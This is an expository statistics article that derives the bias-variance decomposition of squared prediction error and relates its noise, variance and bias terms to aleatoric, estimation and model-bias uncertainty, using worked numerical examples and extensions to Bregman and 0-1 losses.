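# Aleatoric, estimation and model-bias uncertainty in the bias-variance decomposition of squared prediction error

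## The squared-error decomposition and the three uncertainties matched to it

The bias-variance decomposition is a statistical identity that splits the average squared error of a prediction into three parts: how much the outcome itself varies, how much the prediction varies from one training set to the next, and the squared distance between the average prediction and the true average outcome. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to reason about why a fitted model errs. Some have also matched its three parts to aleatoric, estimation and model uncertainty.

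*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physician whose patient may have sepsis. The physician wants to know how uncertain the prediction is for that patient, and a classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. More training data of the same kind will reduce the uncertainty if it comes from a small training set, but not if it comes from variation that nothing on the chart explains or from a model with the wrong functional form. The decomposition is attractive because knowing the size of each part would show which remedy to try. How far it can supply those sizes, and whether they should be called "uncertainty", depends on exactly what the identity states.

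### Inputs, outcomes and training sets

A prediction problem has inputs x, which may be a single number or a whole medical record, and an outcome Y, which has to be a number for squared error. Two cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes. Among all cases in the population with inputs x, the average outcome is the conditional mean, μ(x) = E[Y | x], and the variance of outcomes around that average is the noise variance, σ²(x) = Var(Y | x). Here E stands for a long-run average and the bar means "among cases with". "Noise" is a loose word, since the scatter may come from an imprecise instrument or from real differences between cases that x leaves out.

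An analyst cannot observe μ(x), but can fit a model to a training set, D, of n cases with known inputs and outcomes to get a fitted prediction, f̂(x). D is one of many training sets that could have been drawn, and each of the others would have produced a somewhat different f̂(x). Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, made this dependence explicit by including the training set in the symbol for the fitted function and averaging over every possible training set of the same size. The result is the average prediction, f̄(x). Where training itself involves chance, as with the random starting weights of a neural network, f̄(x) averages over that too. The bias is f̄(x) − μ(x), the error that remains after averaging.

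The following example is small enough to work by hand. The input x takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, and the analyst has four observations at each, so n = 12. The true mean is μ(x) = x + x², which equals 0, 0 and 2 at the three inputs. The noise variance is 1 at every input. The analyst doesn't know μ and fits a straight line by least squares. No straight line passes through all three means, so the model is wrong whatever the data.

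In this example, only the outcomes vary between training sets, and the inputs stay fixed at four of each. Geman and colleagues simplify their one-dimensional illustration in the same way. In most real problems the inputs also vary, which changes the arithmetic, but the identity still holds.

Suppose one draw of twelve outcomes has averages of 0.4 at x = −1, −0.2 at x = 0 and 1.5 at x = 1. Because the inputs average zero, the least-squares intercept is the mean of all twelve outcomes, 1.7/3 = 0.567. The slope is half the difference between the average outcomes at x = 1 and x = −1, (1.5 − 0.4)/2 = 0.55. So this analyst predicts 0.567 at x = 0 and 1.117 at x = 1, where the true averages are 0 and 2. An analyst with a different draw of twelve outcomes would get a different line.

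### Deriving the identity

A model fitted to a randomly drawn training set predicts f̂(x) for a new case with fixed inputs x and outcome Y. The expected squared prediction error at x is the average of (Y − f̂(x))² over draws of both the training set and Y.

Start by subtracting and adding μ(x):

Y − f̂(x) = [Y − μ(x)] + [μ(x) − f̂(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term. Averaging then gives

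E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = E[(Y − μ(x))²] + E[(μ(x) − f̂(x))²] + 2 E[(Y − μ(x)) (μ(x) − f̂(x))]

The cross term is the average of the product of Y − μ(x) and μ(x) − f̂(x). The first factor depends only on the new outcome, and the second depends only on the training set and any randomness in training. If the new outcome is independent of the training set and that randomness, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The average of Y − μ(x) is zero because μ(x) is by definition the average of Y at x, so the cross term is zero however bad the model is. This leaves the noise variance plus the average squared distance between the fitted prediction and the conditional mean.

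For any one training set, the expected squared error on a new case is σ²(x) + (f̂(x) − μ(x))². The second term can't be negative, so no prediction has a lower expected squared error than μ(x). For the analyst above, the expected squared error at x = 0 is 1 + 0.567² = 1.321.

Now break up the distance between f̂(x) and μ(x) by subtracting and adding the average prediction:

μ(x) − f̂(x) = [μ(x) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − f̂(x)]

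Square and average again. The new cross term is 2 E[(μ(x) − f̄(x)) (f̄(x) − f̂(x))]. Here μ(x) − f̄(x) is a fixed number, the same for every training set, so it comes outside the average and leaves E[f̄(x) − f̂(x)] behind. That average is zero, because f̄(x) is the mean of f̂(x). Putting the pieces together:

E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ²(x) + Var(f̂(x)) + (f̄(x) − μ(x))²

Expected squared error is the sum of the noise variance, the variance of the fitted prediction and the squared bias. The derivation requires finite variances, but the noise doesn't have to be normally distributed, and the model doesn't have to be linear or correct. The noise variance may also differ from one input to another, as it does in the version in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). They add that the additive form is specific to squared loss, and that classification has no single three-term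 counterpart.

### The numbers for the straight line

The average line's intercept and slope are the averages of the fitted intercepts and slopes over training sets. Both are weighted sums of outcomes, so we can compute their averages by replacing the observed outcomes in their formulas with the true means 0, 0 and 2. The average intercept is (0 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2/3 and the average slope is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, so the average line is 2/3 + x.

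The variance takes slightly more work. The intercept is the mean of twelve outcomes, each with variance 1, so its variance is 1/12. The slope is half the difference between two means of four outcomes. Each of those means has variance 1/4, their difference has variance 1/2, and halving a quantity divides its variance by four, which leaves 1/8. Intercept and slope are uncorrelated because the inputs balance around zero. Hence

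Var(f̂(x)) = 1/12 + x²/8

Regression textbooks get the same result from a matrix formula, which Gruber and colleagues give as part of the standard prediction interval for a linear model. The variance of the fitted line is the noise variance times x′(X′X)⁻¹x, where X holds a column of ones beside the training inputs, and x here stands for the new input written as the pair (1, x). In this example, X′X has 12 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The curvature of the true function doesn't affect the variance, because μ(x) is the same in every training set.

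| x | μ(x) | f̄(x) | Bias | Noise variance | Variance of f̂(x) | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.333 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.111 | 1.319 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.444 | 1.528 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.667 | −0.333 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.111 | 1.319 |

At x = 0 the sum is 1 + 1/12 + (2/3)² = 1 + 0.083 + 0.444, or 1.528 after rounding. At x = 1 it is 1 + (1/12 + 1/8) + (−1/3)² = 1 + 0.208 + 0.111 = 1.319. The fitted line varies least at x = 0, where all twelve outcomes have equal weight, but its bias is also largest there.

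These figures are in squared units and add only in that form. At x = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the fitted prediction has one of 0.456, but their combined standard deviation is √1.208 = 1.099, not the sum of 1.456. Gruber and colleagues make the same point about the width of a prediction interval, which does not separate into an aleatoric part plus an estimation part even in a correctly specified linear model.

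### When the cross terms do not vanish

Both cross terms vanished for a reason, and each reason can fail.

The decomposition assumes that the test outcome is independent of the data used to fit the line. This assumption fails if the analyst tests the line on one of the twelve outcomes used to fit it. At x = 1, each of the four observed outcomes enters f̂(1) with a weight of 1/12 + 1/8 = 0.208, so the prediction is pulled towards the outcome it is tested on. The cross term now equals minus twice the covariance between outcome and prediction, or −0.417, and the expected squared error drops from 1.319 to 0.903. This is below the noise variance of 1, the lowest expected squared error possible for a prediction made without knowledge of the test outcome. Training error understates the error on new outcomes for the same reason.

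In the doctoral thesis *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2024), Sebastian Gruber (a different Gruber) regards the independence assumption as unproblematic in practice because the input to a prediction counts as a constant. That is fair for a genuinely new case, but less so for the data many researchers have. Baygin and colleagues work with recordings of brain activity in which one person contributes many short segments, and with eye scans in which one patient contributes both eyes. If a patient's outcomes all run above μ(x), and one eye is in the training set while the other is in the test set, f̂(x) already contains part of the test outcome's noise. By their count, 600 segments from 30 people amount to 30 independent units for any claim about a new person.

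The other requirement is that f̄(x) really be the mean of f̂(x). It is tempting to put something more convenient in its place, such as the one model that the analyst has fitted. At x = 0 that model predicts 0.567. Its squared distance from the truth is 0.321, and the average squared distance of other analysts' predictions from it is 0.083 + 0.1² = 0.093. These sum to 0.414, while the correct variance and squared bias sum to 0.528. The missing 0.113 is a cross term that no longer cancels. (Other losses need other kinds of average. For log loss on a yes-or-no outcome, Sebastian Gruber shows that the average has to run over log-odds.)

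### Where the two vocabularies come from

Bias and variance are old terms in estimation theory. Geman and colleagues brought them to people who trained neural networks, in a long tutorial in *Neural Computation*. Their derivation follows the two steps above, but they use the name "bias/variance decomposition" only for the second step, which splits the squared distance between f̂(x) and μ(x). They separate out the noise variance in the first step because it depends on neither the data nor the model.

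"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" bases its argument on two extreme estimators. One fits the data points exactly, so at the observed inputs it has no bias and its variance equals the full noise variance. The other ignores the data and always returns a function chosen in advance, which removes the variance but very likely leaves a large bias. Useful methods fall between these extremes. The dilemma is that a network flexible enough to learn almost anything needs a very large training set to bring its variance down, while a network with built-in assumptions needs less data but is wrong when the assumptions are. The paper is about how machines learn, and it describes these problems in terms of error. The question of what someone is uncertain about came from other work.

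The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" first described probability. Gruber and colleagues trace them to Ian Hacking's 1975 history of probability from Pascal to Laplace, in which an aleatoric probability is the stable frequency of an event and an epistemic one is a degree of belief. Risk analysts later applied the terms to uncertainty in models, and Gruber and colleagues credit Hora (1996) and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) with proposing that total uncertainty decomposes into the two.

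*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and as aleatory if not. The test is pragmatic, and two competent modellers could classify the same uncertainty differently.

The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which set out a method for assessing seismic risk in the United States, defined epistemic uncertainty as the result of incomplete knowledge and aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon. In *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), a review panel found this division ambiguous. One analyst can model earthquakes near a site as arriving at random, while another can model them as coming from faults whose number and position are unknown. Their total uncertainty about future earthquakes is much the same, but the second analyst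 will call far more of it epistemic. The panel also pointed out that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before it is tossed, when the uncertainty is all aleatory, as after it has landed but is still covered, when the uncertainty is all epistemic.

The terms reached machine learning in the 2010s, where "epistemic" took on a narrower meaning. According to Gruber and colleagues, Hora used epistemic uncertainty to mean uncertainty from missing knowledge, which could include expert judgement, further variables and the right class of model. Researchers working with deep neural networks tended to assume that the network was flexible enough to represent the true relationship, so they left bias out of epistemic uncertainty and used the term only for uncertainty about the parameters, which more training data would remove.

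### The match

Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty with a formula, the noise variance Var(Y | x), instead of asking what is reducible. Epistemic uncertainty is all the remaining uncertainty in a prediction, and they follow the common practice of dividing it into estimation and model uncertainty. Estimation uncertainty arises because the analyst fits the model on a finite sample, so the fitted parameters vary from sample to sample. Model uncertainty arises because the class of models may not contain the truth.

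They then write out the decomposition and match each term to a type of uncertainty. The noise variance corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and does not depend on the fitted model. The variance of the fitted prediction over training sets corresponds to estimation uncertainty. The bias relates to model uncertainty. In the running example at x = 0, aleatoric uncertainty is 1, estimation uncertainty is 0.083 and model uncertainty is 0.444.

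Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make the same three-way assignment in *Position*, a paper on the gaps in current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, and subdivide the variance and the bias. They split the variance into a part due to which data were drawn and a part due to randomness in training. They split the bias into approximation error, which even the best model in the class has, and estimation bias, which is the gap between that best model and the average fitted one. In the running example, the variance has no training part because least squares gives one answer per data set. The bias is all approximation error because the average line is also the best line.

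Sebastian Gruber uses the example of predicting a coin toss, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails, by the share of heads in n earlier tosses. If the true chance of heads is p, the noise variance is p(1 − p), the prediction variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the bias is zero. For p = 0.3 and n = 10, the noise variance is 0.21 and the prediction variance is 0.021. More tosses shrink the prediction variance towards zero, as epistemic uncertainty should shrink, but leave the noise variance at 0.21. Gruber notes that this is one way to quantify aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and that Bayesian modelling and risk engineering have others.

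The argument for matching each term to an uncertainty is that the term responds to the remedy the uncertainty's name suggests. If the straight-line analyst has forty observations at each input instead of four, the variance at x = 0 falls from 0.083 to 0.008, while the squared bias stays at 0.444 and the noise variance at 1. If the analyst fits a curve instead of a line, the squared bias falls to zero.

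The three pairings are not equally close. Noise variance and aleatoric uncertainty are the same because Gruber and colleagues define one as the other, so the only open question is whether the definition is a good one. Variance over training sets is a natural measure of estimation uncertainty, and statisticians have long used it that way. Bias and model uncertainty are related but not identical. Model uncertainty concerns the distance between the truth and the best model in the class, while bias concerns the distance between the truth and the average fitted model. These distances can differ because regularisation (a penalty that keeps a fitted model from following its data too closely) can pull the average fitted model away from the best one.

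"All the remaining uncertainty" is also a broad definition. It covers everything besides the scatter of outcomes that could make a prediction wrong, including things that have no term in the identity. Jiménez and colleagues list one of these, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes after training, as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty. When the test cases come from the same population as the training cases, variance and squared bias together account for all of the expected squared error above the noise, but they don't necessarily account for everything an analyst doesn't know.

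### Names that clash

The word "approximation" can refer to either of the two epistemic terms, depending on the paper. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in their widely used survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use "approximation uncertainty" for uncertainty about how well the fitted model matches the best model in its class, which is estimation uncertainty in the sense above. Learning theorists use "approximation error" for the gap between the best model in the class and the truth, which corresponds to the bias. Gruber and colleagues chose "estimation uncertainty" to avoid this confusion.

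"Model uncertainty" is more ambiguous. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it for uncertainty about the choice of model class, and they warn in a footnote that readers may take it to mean uncertainty about one fitted model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use it for all epistemic uncertainty and call the problem of a wrong model class "model bias". "Model-bias uncertainty" is the safer name for the part matched to squared bias.

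| Authors | Nearest to noise variance | Nearest to variance of f̂(x) | Nearest to squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber and colleagues | aleatoric uncertainty | estimation uncertainty | model uncertainty |
| Jiménez and colleagues | aleatoric uncertainty | estimation uncertainty (data and procedural) | model uncertainty (approximation error and estimation bias) |
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | aleatoric uncertainty | approximation uncertainty | model uncertainty |
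| Haußmann and colleagues | aleatoric or data uncertainty | data variability and training variability | model bias, or misspecification |

The three uncertainties match the terms of the decomposition only approximately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, for instance, measure approximation uncertainty from the best model in the class rather than the average fitted model, so it includes any estimation bias as well as the variance.

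"Statistical uncertainty" also has conflicting meanings. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it as a synonym for aleatoric uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues, writing for physicists, use it for uncertainty that shrinks as data accumulate, so under their classification no uncertainty can be both statistical and aleatoric. Many software packages report "aleatoric" and "epistemic" figures that come from dividing up a model's own predictive variance, which is a different calculation from the one derived here.

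### A theorem, an interpretation and an estimate

The term "bias-variance decomposition" often covers three separate claims. One is the identity itself, a theorem that holds for any model given independence and the right mean, so no experiment could count against it.

The idea that the decomposition's terms measure three kinds of uncertainty is an interpretation, and people can reasonably dispute it. The variance and the bias describe a population of training sets, nearly all of which nobody will ever collect. The analyst who predicted 0.567 at x = 0 has a squared distance from the truth of 0.321, while the theorem's figure of 0.528 is an average over every analyst who might have been in that position. Calling that average this analyst's uncertainty requires an argument beyond the algebra.

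Estimating the terms from real data is a further problem. Every figure in the running example depended on knowing μ(x) and σ²(x), which the example stipulated. Gruber and colleagues quote a standard textbook by James and co-authors, according to which one generally cannot compute the bias or variance of a learning method from a real data set because the true conditional mean is unknown. Test error alone is not enough to separate the terms. Suppose the analyst could measure the expected squared error at x = 0 perfectly and found 1.528. That figure could come from the curved truth above with noise variance 1, or from a straight-line truth with no bias and noise variance 1.410.

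## Choosing the features, the population and the loss

Both μ(x) and σ²(x) are averages over cases with inputs x, so they are defined only once an analyst has chosen the features in x and the population of cases. The identity also depends on scoring errors by squared distance. Changing any of these choices can move error from one term to another, even when the outcomes and predictions stay the same.

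### Leaving out a variable

Suppose a variable Z affects the outcome but isn't among the inputs, such as a blood test that nobody ordered. Write m(x, z) for the average outcome among cases with inputs x and Z = z. The distance of an outcome from μ(x) breaks up by the same trick as before:

Y − μ(x) = [Y − m(x, Z)] + [m(x, Z) − μ(x)]

Square both sides and average over all cases with inputs x. Among cases that also share a value of Z, the first bracket averages zero and the second is constant, so the cross term is zero in every such group and therefore overall. This leaves the law of total variance:

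Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z) | x] + E[(m(x, Z) − μ(x))² | x]

The noise variance without Z equals the average noise variance with Z, plus the average squared shift in the mean due to Z.

Suppose Y = X + Z + ε, where ε is noise with variance 1 and Z is +1 or −1 with equal chance whatever X is. If an analyst records only X, the conditional mean is μ(x) = x. At X = 3, half the cases average 4 and half average 2. Both averages are 1 away from μ(3) = 3, so Z adds 1² = 1 to the variance from ε, and the noise variance is 1 + 1 = 2. If the analyst also records Z, the conditional mean is x + z and the noise variance is 1.

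If both analysts predict x for every case, each has an expected squared error of 2. The first analyst attributes all of it to noise. For the second, the prediction is 1 too low when Z = +1 and 1 too high when Z = −1, so half the error is noise and half is squared bias. Gruber and colleagues point out that, in the general formula, the average squared shift is aleatoric for someone working with x alone and epistemic for someone working with the full set of variables. They take this as a reason to doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty separate clearly. It is enough to conclude, more mildly, that the separation depends on the choice of x and is exact once x is fixed.

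A more flexible model doesn't solve this problem. Gruber and colleagues point out that even a neural network can be free of model uncertainty only if the data contain every relevant feature, measured without error. Although a network can learn any function of X, it can't learn m(x, z) from X alone because m also depends on z.

If Z and X are related, the slope on X in a model without Z includes part of Z's effect. In the example, if Z tended to be +1 when X was high, the slope on X would be above 1. This larger slope is appropriate for predicting in the same population, where a high X is a sign of a high Z, but it becomes a problem if the link between X and Z later changes.

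### Cases where the noise looks too small

Leaving out Z can only raise the average noise variance, but Gruber and colleagues show that the reduced model can underestimate the noise for particular values of Z.

Suppose that among patients with identical charts, half have a 0.9 chance of recovery and half have a 0.5 chance, depending on the result of an unrecorded test. Without the test, the chance is 0.7 and the noise variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With it, the noise variance is 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. The average of these, 0.17, plus the squared shift in the chance, 0.2² = 0.04, equals 0.21, as the formula requires. But a physician who used 0.21 for a patient in the second group would understate the noise. The chance of a yes-or-no outcome determines both its mean and its variance, so omitting a variable generally changes both.

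With numerical outcomes, Z may affect only the variance. Suppose half the scores in a data set come from careful raters with a noise variance of 1 and half from careless raters with a noise variance of 9, and the data set doesn't record who gave which score. The noise variance over all the scores is then 5, so a 90% interval based on a normal distribution extends 1.645 × √5 = 3.68 on either side of the mean. If each rater's noise is normal, this interval contains nearly all of the careful raters' scores but only 78% of the careless raters'. As Gruber and colleagues point out, the usual training methods would make no use of a rater's identity even if the data included it, because it doesn't improve the prediction of the mean.

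### What "irreducible" means

Gruber and colleagues use the example of a fair die. With no features, the best prediction is 3.5 and the noise variance is 35/12, or about 2.92, all of it aleatoric. If the features included exact measurements of the same die's starting position and every rotation, physics would determine the result and the noise variance would be zero.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible given these features. A larger sample or a better model of the same x can't bring the expected squared error below σ²(x), but a new feature might. Gruber and colleagues object to defining aleatoric uncertainty as "that which is irreducible" without specifying what that means, partly because the word draws attention to sample size, and people planning a study may forget that they can also add features or measure them more carefully.

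Haußmann and colleagues agree about dice but think the argument doesn't apply to radioactive decay. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment at which an atom decays is random by physical law, and no further feature would predict it. They count both kinds of randomness as aleatoric because a decomposition doesn't distinguish them. For the same reason, a noise variance estimated from hospital records doesn't show how much of the noise a better test could remove.

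### Errors in the recorded data

Measuring an input with error is a milder form of omitting it. Let T be a patient's true blood pressure, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = T + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The chart holds only a cuff reading, X = T + error, where the error also has variance 1. If T, the noise and the error are normal and independent, patients with reading x have true pressures with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. The best prediction of Y from the reading is therefore x/2, and the noise variance given the reading is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.

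With a worse cuff, whose error variance is 9, the best prediction is x/10 and the noise variance is 1.9. As the error variance grows, the slope approaches zero and the noise variance approaches 2, its value with no reading. Gruber and colleagues describe omitted variables as this limiting case of measurement error.

The halved slope does not count as bias in the identity, because μ(x) is the mean outcome given the reading. It would count as bias if the clinic bought a perfect cuff and kept the old model. For a patient with a true pressure of 2, the model would then predict 1, but the average outcome would be 2.

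If the errors in a recorded numerical outcome are independent and average zero, their variance adds to the noise variance. But a gauge that reads 0.5 too high shifts μ(x) by 0.5, and the shift won't show up in test error if the same gauge measured the test outcomes.

When the outcome is yes or no, even random labelling errors can shift the mean. Gruber and colleagues show that the chance of a recorded "yes" is the chance of a true "yes", plus the chance of a false "yes", minus the chance of a false "no". Suppose 10% of patients with inputs x have a disease and the labeller gets a random 10% of cases wrong. Because far more patients are healthy than sick, 9% of patients get a false "yes" and only 1% get a false "no". The recorded rate is therefore 0.10 + 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.18, and a model trained on unlimited data would predict 0.18. Its bias is zero if Y means the recorded label and 0.08 if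 Y means the disease. Gruber and colleagues class this gap as model uncertainty that a larger sample cannot reduce.

Who did the labelling can also be an omitted variable. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while colleagues agreed on about 71% at one institute and 84% at another. Some of the apparent noise in the pooled codes therefore comes from differences between institutes, and a model trained on one institute's codes will be biased when predicting another's.

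### One input or a whole population

Everything so far has concerned a single x. Researchers usually report averages over many inputs, and as *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) notes, "bias" and "variance" can refer to either. For new cases drawn independently of the training set, the averages still add up:

average squared error = average of σ²(x) + average of Var(f̂(x)) + average of (f̄(x) − μ(x))²

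The straight-line example had inputs −1, 0 and 1. If they are equally common among new cases, the average noise variance is 1, the average variance of the fitted prediction is 0.167 and the average squared bias is 0.222, for a total expected squared error of 1.389. The biases must be squared before averaging because they can cancel. Here they are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3, which average to zero even though the model is biased at every input.

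These averages depend on the mix of inputs. Suppose that after training, 80% of new cases have x = 0 and 10% have each of the other values. The figures at each x stay the same, but the average variance falls to 0.108, the average squared bias rises to 0.378 and the total becomes 1.486. If the analyst then retrains the model on data with this new mix, the figures at each x change as well. The average fitted line becomes 0.2 + x instead of 0.667 + x, and the average squared bias falls to 0.160. The bias of a wrong model therefore depends on where its training data lie, because least squares fits best where there are the most data.

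The squared bias is larger for inputs outside the training range. At x = 2 the true mean is 2 + 2² = 6, while the original average line gives 2.667. The squared bias there is 11.1, fifty times the average over the training inputs. The analyst could not have seen from the twelve training outcomes that it would be this large.

The population also depends on which records the analyst keeps. Suppose 20% of patients with inputs x are ill, half the ill patients have incomplete records, and every healthy patient has a complete one. An analyst who discards incomplete records will find an illness rate of 0.1/0.9, or 11%. Gruber and colleagues show that discarding them is harmless only if completeness is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same x.

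### When the conditional mean changes after training

A shift in the mix of inputs doesn't change μ(x), but a shift in the distribution of an omitted variable can. In the earlier example, Y = X + Z + noise, and the model has learned to predict x. If Z is +1 in 80% of new cases instead of half, the conditional mean becomes x + 0.6, which gives the model a squared bias of 0.6² = 0.36. The variance of Z falls from 1 to 0.64, so the noise variance, Var(Y | x), falls from 2 to 1.64. The total is still 2, so an analyst watching only the average squared error would see no change. If the analyst had recorded Z and fitted x + z, the shift would have introduced no bias.

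The error usually changes when the population does. At x = 0 in the straight-line example, the average prediction is 0.667 and the true mean is 0. If the true mean drops to −0.5, the squared bias rises from 0.444 to 1.361 and the total from 1.528 to 2.444. If the true mean rises to 0.667, the bias disappears and the total falls to 1.083. The identity holds in each case as long as μ(x) and σ²(x) describe the new population, but the identity has no separate term for the change, which combines with any existing bias.

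Haußmann and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy for physicists lists this change as "domain shift", alongside training variability, data variability and model bias. They measure it by the distance between the distribution of outcomes given x in the training population and in the population where the model is used. They class it as epistemic because it concerns where the model is valid, and as systematic because more data from the old population won't reduce it. They add that analysts typically cannot observe this distance, and that a method for estimating uncertainty may or may not give a higher estimate when the population has changed.

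Gruber and colleagues show that the distribution of outcomes given x carries over to a new setting if the outcome depends on x and any omitted variables in the same way as before, and those variables have the same distribution as before among cases with the same x. The distribution of x itself may differ. Their example is a photographer who trains a classifier on pictures of animals from European cities and zoos, then uses it on safari pictures. People label a picture of an elephant "elephant" wherever it was taken, so with unlimited data the move would do no harm. With real data, the training set contains few elephants, so the classifier's estimation uncertainty for them is high. If the training set contains no zebras, the theory does not help with them.

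### Losses that keep three terms

A loss is a rule that measures how wrong a prediction is, and it determines which prediction is best. The best prediction is the mean outcome for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most common class for 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one.

The simple sum of noise variance, variance and squared bias is specific to squared error. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) shows by example that it fails for absolute error. An outcome is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities a/4, 1/2 and (2 − a)/4, and the model always predicts 2. For any a between 0 and 2, the median is 1, so the best prediction is 1 and the model's prediction is always 1 away from it. But predicting 2 instead of 1 raises the expected absolute error by a/2, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the distance between the two predictions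 doesn't determine the extra error.

Bregman divergences are a family of losses that avoid this problem. Each starts from a smooth function F that curves upwards everywhere, with slope F′:

D(a, b) = F(a) − F(b) − F′(b)(a − b)

This is the height of F at a above the tangent line at b, so it is zero when a = b and positive otherwise. With F(u) = u², it is the squared error (a − b)². With F(u) = u log u + (1 − u) log(1 − u), it gives log loss for a yes-or-no outcome, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened.

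Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that the expected loss at a fixed x always splits as

E[D(Y, f̂)] = E[D(Y, μ)] + D(μ, f*) + E[D(f*, f̂)]

The terms are noise, bias and variance. The decomposition still uses the mean outcome μ, but it replaces the average prediction f̄ with a "central prediction" f*, the value at which F′(f*) equals the average of F′(f̂). *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes f* as an ordinary mean in a transformed space. To calculate it, one transforms the predictions with F′, averages them and transforms the result back.

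The split follows from a line of algebra that holds for any a, b and c:

D(a, c) = D(a, b) + D(b, c) + [F′(b) − F′(c)](a − b)

The derivation takes the same two steps as for squared error. First, we substitute Y, μ and f̂ for a, b and c. The last term averages to zero because Y − μ does and the new outcome is independent of the training set. Second, we substitute μ, f* and f̂ for a, b and c, and the last term averages to zero because of how f* was chosen.

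The same models can be unbiased under squared error and slightly biased under log loss. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 0.7, and half of all training sets produce a prediction of 0.5 and half produce 0.9. Under squared error, the average prediction is 0.7, so the bias is zero. The noise variance of 0.21 and the variance of 0.04 add up to the total error of 0.25. For log loss, the central prediction comes from averaging the log-odds. The odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, which average to 3 to 1 on the log scale, so the central prediction is 0.75. The noise is then 0.611, the variance 0.112 and the bias 0.006, for a total of 0.729.

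*Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Gruber and Buettner, 2023) extends the split to all strictly proper scores, which are losses for predicted probability distributions that only the true distribution minimises on average. (This is Sebastian Gruber, not the Cornelia Gruber of "Gruber and colleagues". The paper writes the two arguments of the divergence in the opposite order from Pfau.) The variance term becomes the Bregman Information, which is a convex function's average value minus its value at the average input. For log loss on a yes-or-no outcome, the function is ln(1 + eᵘ), where u is the log-odds. In the example, that gives (ln 2 + ln 10)/2 − ln 4 = 0.112, as before. The calculation needs only the predictions, not the true chance.

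*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* called it an open question which losses allow an additive split. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answers it for continuous, nonnegative losses that are zero only when the prediction equals the outcome. Heskes calls a split "clean" if the noise doesn't depend on the predictions, the variance doesn't depend on the outcomes, the bias depends only on the central prediction and the central outcome, and the three add up to the expected loss. The only losses with a clean split are Bregman divergences, possibly after an invertible change of variable. The only symmetric loss among them is squared distance, again up to such a change.

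This rules out absolute error and other losses that analysts choose to give less weight to outliers, since Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers. Heskes also applies the result to 0-1 loss. That loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it fits the continuity condition awkwardly, but a small example shows directly that it has no clean split.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) go further in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, arguing that measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are consequences of the loss and other modelling choices, not independent quantities. On that view, two analysts who report different figures for the same model may be using different losses.

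### When more variance means fewer mistakes

The true chance of "yes" is still 0.7. A classifier estimates this chance and answers "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2. The best answer is "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time.

If the estimate is 0.4 for every training set, the classifier always predicts "no" and is wrong 70% of the time. If instead 70% of training sets give 0.25 and 30% give 0.75, the average is still 0.4, but the classifier predicts "yes" for 30% of training sets. Its error rate falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The same spread around an average of 0.6 raises the error rate.

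| Average estimate | Variance of the estimate | Training sets answering "yes" | Expected squared error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0.300 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.0525 | 30% | 0.353 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 0.220 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.0525 | 70% | 0.273 | 0.42 |

Variance adds 0.0525 to the squared error in both cases. It lowers the error rate by 0.12 when the average estimate is on the wrong side of 1/2 and raises it by 0.12 when the average estimate is on the right side. A variance term that doesn't depend on the outcomes can't account for both changes in the error rate.

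Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, derives the general rule. If p is the true chance, the error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p, plus |2p − 1| times the share of training sets whose estimate falls on the wrong side of 0.5. Here that is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.58. The distance between the average estimate and p doesn't appear in the formula. An estimate of 0.51 for every training set would be badly biased as a probability but still give the best possible classification. Friedman uses this to explain why some crude methods, such as naive Bayes (which treats the features as unrelated within each class), often classify well despite poor probability estimates.

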